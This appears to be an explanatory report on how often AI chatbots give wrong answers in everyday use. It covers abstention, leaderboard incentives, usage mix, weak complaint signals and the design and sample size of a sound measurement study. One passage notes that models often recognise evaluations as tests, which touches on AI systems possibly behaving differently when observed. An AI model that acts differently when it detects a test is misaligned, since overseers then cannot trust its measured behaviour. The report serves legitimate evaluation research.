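OpenAI argued in September 2025 that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it's unsure, and that its newest models already hallucinate less. The results for its small models support this. gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers on SimpleQA as o4-mini, and its accuracy was only two points lower.

The best newer evidence came a year later from Artificial Analysis, which found that GPT-6 Astra guessed far less often than its predecessor without losing accuracy. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a very low error rate, but it leaves about half of the questions unanswered.

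Incentives are changing too. Kalai and colleagues had argued that separate hallucination tests achieve little while the main leaderboards reward guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in the firm's main index. It gives another 5% to how often the model abstains, rather than answering wrongly, on the questions it doesn't get right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. It earns 10 × 0.6 + 5 × (1 − 20/40), or 8.5 index points. If it guesses on ten of the questions it had left blank and gets half of them right, it earns 10 × 0.65 + 5 × (1 − 25/35), or about 7.9. Guessing with a 50% chance of being right therefore lowers its index score in this example, though it would raise its score on a test that counts only correct answers.

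*OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 essay in The Algorithmic Bridge, is more pessimistic. It argues that three years of work since ChatGPT's release had brought only a "moderate reduction" in errors, far too little for serious use. It says that penalising wrong answers would help but probably can't solve the problem, because a model often can't detect that a question differs from those it was trained on.

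The essay's example is a riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. In the familiar version, the boy's father has died in an accident and the surgeon is his mother. In the changed version, the mother has died and the surgeon is the father, but models gave answers such as "the boy's other mother". A model is unlikely to abstain when it mistakes a new question for a familiar one.

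In 2026, Topaz and colleagues judged that even the newest models remain unreliable when they write references from memory. Fan and colleagues found that year that about 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's checked claims and programming answers failed their test, even with web search.

The evidence supports the optimists' view that errors have become rarer on most factual questions, especially when a model can search. The essay's "moderate reduction" was already too pessimistic for ChatGPT when the essay appeared, since OpenAI had just measured a fall of more than three quarters between GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking. The essay's argument about unfamiliar questions is stronger, because abstaining helps only when a model can detect that it might be wrong. Models often can for obscure facts, as GPT-5-mini's mostly sensible abstentions in Kalai and colleagues' experiment suggest, but nobody has shown that they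 are equally good at detecting when they have misread a question.

The pessimists are also right that progress isn't automatic. The guess rates of OpenAI's models rose for much of 2026 before they fell, and Anthropic's rose over the summer even as its models became more capable. A company can already reduce wrong answers from memory, as Google did with Gemini 4, but its models will then leave more questions unanswered.

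### A lower rate can still mean more errors

All of these figures are rates. The total number of errors also depends on how much people use the models:

number of wrong answers = error rate × number of answers

The total number of wrong answers can rise even as the error rate falls, if use grows enough. Suppose chatbots give one million answers a day and 20% of them, or 200,000, are wrong. If the error rate then falls to 5% while use grows tenfold, they give 500,000 wrong answers a day, two and a half times as many as before.

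The total number of errors falls only if use grows by a smaller factor than the error rate drops. Between GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking, the share of answers with a major error fell from 20.6% to 4.8%, a factor of 4.3. If people asked more than 4.3 times as many questions of this kind, they would receive more answers with major errors than before, even if everyone had switched to gpt-5-thinking.

Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know the error rate, but a court clerk or journal editor who has to deal with every invented citation needs to know the total number. That total can keep growing for years while the models improve.

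## Why is the everyday rate hard to measure, and what would a good estimate need?

ChatGPT alone handled more than 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, according to the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) puts its weekly users at about 700 million by mid-2025, which means roughly 25 messages per user each week. If 2% of the answers were wrong, the average user would get about one wrong answer every two weeks. At 10%, it would be two or three a week. Published figures aren't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

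### Users miss errors and seldom complain

Counting complaints would be the easiest way to estimate the rate, but it would miss the many errors that users don't notice and the many that they notice but don't report.

Even people looking for errors miss most of them. In Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers, a typical human annotator found only about 20% of the errors that reviewers later confirmed. Ordinary users mostly don't look for errors. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that people kept relying on a chatbot's answers even when they had fact-checking tools available. Some users always checked and others never did, and the difference came from the users themselves, so complaints come mainly from the kind of person who checks.

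A chatbot's manner also affects whether people notice its errors. Yazan and colleagues found that a warmer chatbot led people to agree with more of its incorrect answers. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) describes a similar result from Liao and Sundar, who found that people put more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". A company could therefore receive fewer complaints after making its chatbot friendlier, even if the chatbot was no more accurate.

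Dissatisfied users often don't say so. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), 146 people planned trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with several leading chatbots. In 72% of the 2,124 conversations, the participants gave the chatbot no feedback, and in another 25% they gave only praise. Just 3.3% contained any criticism. But in a questionnaire afterwards, the same people gave the plan less than full marks for practical use in 41% of conversations. An impractical plan isn't necessarily false, but there is little reason to expect people to be more forthcoming about factual errors.

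Complaints also over-represent obvious errors. Suppose 100 answers contain one obvious error and five subtle ones, and users notice 80% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. On average, they notice 1.3 of the six errors, and obvious errors make up about 60% of those noticed but only a sixth of the total. If an update then halves the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones unchanged, the number of errors users notice falls by 31%, while the total falls by only 8%.

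Some complaints are also mistaken, since a user who believes a misconception may report a correct answer that contradicts it. A company can catch these by reviewing the complaints, but the review won't reveal errors that users didn't report.

### The mix of tasks drives the average

Much of what people ask chatbots to do involves no checkable facts. UNU reports that ChatGPT use as of June 2025 was 29% practical guidance (about a third of it tutoring), 24% seeking information and 24% writing, which includes a lot of editing. A reply that shortens an email can hardly be false, though a cover letter can include an invented qualification. A reply about visa rules consists almost entirely of checkable claims.

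The overall error rate is the average of the rates for each kind of use, weighted by how common each is. The figures in this example are made up:

| Kind of use | Share of answers | Error rate | Wrong answers per 100 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting and similar tasks | 60% | 1% | 0.6 |
| Everyday factual questions | 30% | 8% | 2.4 |
| Hard or specialised questions | 10% | 30% | 3.0 |
| All | 100% | 6.0% | 6.0 |

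Half of the errors come from a tenth of the use. If ten percentage points of use move from the first group to the last, the overall rate rises to 0.5 + 2.4 + 6.0 = 8.9%, nearly 50% higher, though the model is the same. A tester who left out the first group because it contains few facts would get 13.5% from the original mix, which is correct as a rate for factual questions but not for all use.

Shifts of this size happen. UNU reports that seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages while writing fell from 36% to 24%. With the error rates in the table, moving ten percentage points of messages from rewriting to everyday questions would add 0.7 percentage points to the overall error rate. Users could therefore see more errors even if a model improved somewhat, because they had begun to trust it with harder tasks.

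The mix of uses also differs between groups of users. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) sorted Australian conversations from WildChat and found 33% writing, 20% seeking information, 17% self-expression and 15% practical guidance. That is more writing and self-expression, and much less practical guidance, than in OpenAI's global data. Some of the difference may be due to who used WildChat rather than to how Australians use ChatGPT. Whatever the cause, an error rate measured on these chats would have to be reweighted before it could represent ChatGPT use as a whole.

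Broad categories hide differences that matter for accuracy. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used software to group the conversations by content instead of by OpenAI's categories, and found many health questions in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and current affairs in Nigeria. OpenAI's "practical guidance" category can cover both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice. A model may get one kind wrong more often than the other, so weighting error rates by such broad categories could still give a misleading average.

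The error rate also depends on the form of the question. In a study of health answers described in AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026), researchers rated 32% of answers to open-ended questions highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give 19.5%, but most real health questions are open-ended, so the figure for real use would be closer to 32%. Testers have good reason to prefer closed questions because they are much easier to mark.

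Topic can make an even bigger difference. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites work by Volk and colleagues in which only 0.6% of academic references were hallucinated, on scientific topics with a broad, established consensus. Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented about 20% of its references on mental health.

Using a language model to play the user and supply the questions would probably give too low an error rate. Wang and colleagues compared simulated and real users on the same kinds of planning task. The simulated users wrote almost five times as much per message, were polite in nearly every conversation and almost always praised the answer. Real users asked for specific things, such as a weather forecast or a link to a course, and their conversations had significantly more hallucinations. The comparison is imperfect, because the real users marked their own conversations while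 annotators marked the simulated ones, and the simulated users talked only to GPT models.

### One name, several products

"ChatGPT", "Claude" and "Gemini" each cover several models, and each model can run with more or less reasoning and with search on or off. The choice of model and settings changes the results a great deal. According to OpenAI's figures from late 2025, 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers contained an error with search on, compared with about 16.8% with search off. If those rates held, the average would be 9.2% if the model used search for 80% of its answers and about 12% if it used search for half. In Saturn's test of financial questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed about twice as often as Claude Opus 5.

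The product behind a name also changes over time, and users may not notice. OpenAI tests updated versions of its older models, so a model's launch figures may no longer describe it a few months later. In February 2026, Google switched to answering many election questions with lists of links. An error rate for "Gemini" in general is therefore an average over models, settings and dates, and is useful only if the tester records all three.

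### Companies decide what outsiders see

Sheahan and Carroll point out that users' conversations are private, so companies usually can't share them. Privacy is a sound reason to keep the chats confidential, but it doesn't explain which statistics a company releases.

OpenAI has published figures up to the third quarter of 2026 on what people of different ages discuss with ChatGPT, and in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* it invites researchers to download usage data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans, which the company says understates use at work and in education. Outsiders can still use the published data to weight error rates roughly by how people use ChatGPT.

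The companies' summaries of how people use their models don't include error rates for the same topics. The closest are OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 in five fields, such as law and finance, but those fields don't match the topics in its usage data. In 2026 OpenAI moved much of its published testing to flagged conversations, which can't give an everyday rate. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella object that outside researchers can't re-analyse the companies' summaries, so they can't apply a different definition of an error or a finer set of topics.

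### Designing a sound study

A good estimate would start from a random sample of conversations whose users had agreed to take part. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella show that people will donate their conversations. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users to export their complete histories, and a script on each person's own computer removed names and contact details before the upload. These histories have an advantage over WildChat because the donors had their conversations before anyone asked for them, while WildChat's users knew from the start that others would read their chats. The exports also contain the answers people received, with details of the model, so researchers can check those answers instead of generating new ones.

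Working from real conversations also avoids the problem that models often recognise when they are being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

Using only chats that people agree to share also biases the sample. All the donors did paid online micro-work, two thirds were men, and their median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. People with embarrassing or confidential chats may have refused. A better study would invite a random sample of users and compare those who agreed with those who didn't, at least by age, country and amount of use. It would also have to cover people who use Gemini or an assistant built into WhatsApp, because ChatGPT exports don't include them.

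The researchers would have to choose between measuring the rate for the average answer and the rate for the average user. Half of the donors had 60 conversations or fewer, but the mean was 162 because a minority had several hundred. A random sample of conversations would come mostly from heavy users, who may see fewer errors because they have learned which questions a chatbot handles well, or more because they ask harder ones.

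Next, the researchers would sort the conversations by task, check a larger share of those from error-prone tasks, and then weight the results by each task's share of actual use. With the made-up rates in the table above, the most efficient split puts about a quarter of the checks on the hard questions, which make up only a tenth of use. This split gives the same precision as a plain random sample but requires checking nearly 40% fewer answers.

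The definition of an error should be set before checking starts and kept the same throughout. Otherwise a change in the test can look like a change in the model, as probably happened with OpenAI's two tests of GPT-5 Thinking. The definition should cover omissions and "unsure" verdicts, and should distinguish a date that is off by a day from a wrong dose of a medicine. Checkers should also judge each answer by what was true on the day the user received it, or a correct answer about a tax rate will look wrong if the rate has since changed.

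An AI grader could do most of the checking, with experts reviewing a random subsample so that researchers can correct for the grader's errors. The experts must review answers that the grader passed as well as those it flagged, and the sample of passed answers must be large. If they review 300 passed answers and find nothing wrong, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as 1%, which would be half of all errors if the overall error rate were 2%.

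Researchers would then have to repeat the study, ideally several times a year. OpenAI warns that a product change, a new tool, a world event or the season can change what people ask. So each round needs a fresh sample to measure what users now experience. It also needs a fixed set of old conversations, replayed with the current models, to show whether the models have improved. Regrading some old answers would reveal any jump in the error rate caused by a new grader.

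Finally, a good estimate needs a baseline for comparison. Whether a 6% error rate is good or bad depends on whether a person with a search engine would get 3% or 12% of the same questions wrong. A fair comparison gives people the same questions and a similar amount of time, and has checkers mark both sets of answers without knowing which is which. It could also measure what people believe after any checking of their own. Yazan and colleagues found that users who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, so people correct some wrong answers before acting on them.

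### How many answers to check

For a simple random sample, the number of answers needed to measure a rate p to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Estimating an error rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, requires about 3,000 answers (3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005²). Halving the margin requires four times as many, about 12,000.

Comparing two models takes more answers than measuring one. If one has a true error rate of 2% and the other 1.5%, a study needs almost 11,000 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An announced improvement of that size may be due to chance if it was measured on far fewer answers.

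The formula assumes the answers are independent, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. Suppose a study takes ten answers from each of 300 users, and the correlation between errors in the same user's answers is 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what it would be with independent answers, so the study needs about 5,700 answers to match the precision of 3,000 independent ones. Taking one answer per user avoids this problem but requires 3,000 users.

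Serious errors are even harder to measure because they are rarer. Sheahan and Carroll point out that with 100,000 samples, a problem has to occur at a rate of about 0.003% for a 95% chance of seeing it once. By the same rule, an error that occurs in one answer in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 answers. One or two examples wouldn't be enough to tell whether the rate had doubled.

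Collecting 3,000 answers is easy, but checking them takes a long time. If an expert needed half an hour for each, checking them all would take 1,500 hours, or most of a year for one person. That is a lot of work for a university group, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily do it.

### What comes nearest today

Several existing projects have important parts of such a study, but none has all of them.

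| Effort | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 tests on ChatGPT prompts | Prompts meant to represent real use; a grader that checks the web | A published sampling method; a stable test; outside checks |
| OpenAI's deployment simulation | About 1.3 million recent conversations, from users who allow such use | A grader for ordinary factual errors; other companies' products |
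| WildChat replays by Sheahan and Carroll | Public prompts that any company's model can answer | Recent conversations; fact-checking |
| AuthenHallu | Real answers labelled by hand | Current models; a sample that represents all use |
| Exports collected by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Complete, fairly recent histories with details of the model | Any measure of accuracy; a random sample of users |
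| AISI's trials with UK participants | A comparison with web search | Error rates for answers; everyday topics |

OpenAI is closest to a good estimate because it already has a random sample, usage data and a grader that can search the web. It would mainly have to use them together, keep the method fixed and let outside experts check a subsample. Other companies presumably have similar records, but comparing them would be fair only if they all used the same definition of an error and the same grader.

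Outsiders could best estimate the everyday error rate by fact-checking donated conversations. Checking one recent answer from each of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's 1,252 donors would be enough to measure a 2% error rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. The result would apply only to ChatGPT, and the sample would have to be reweighted to represent people unlike these donors.
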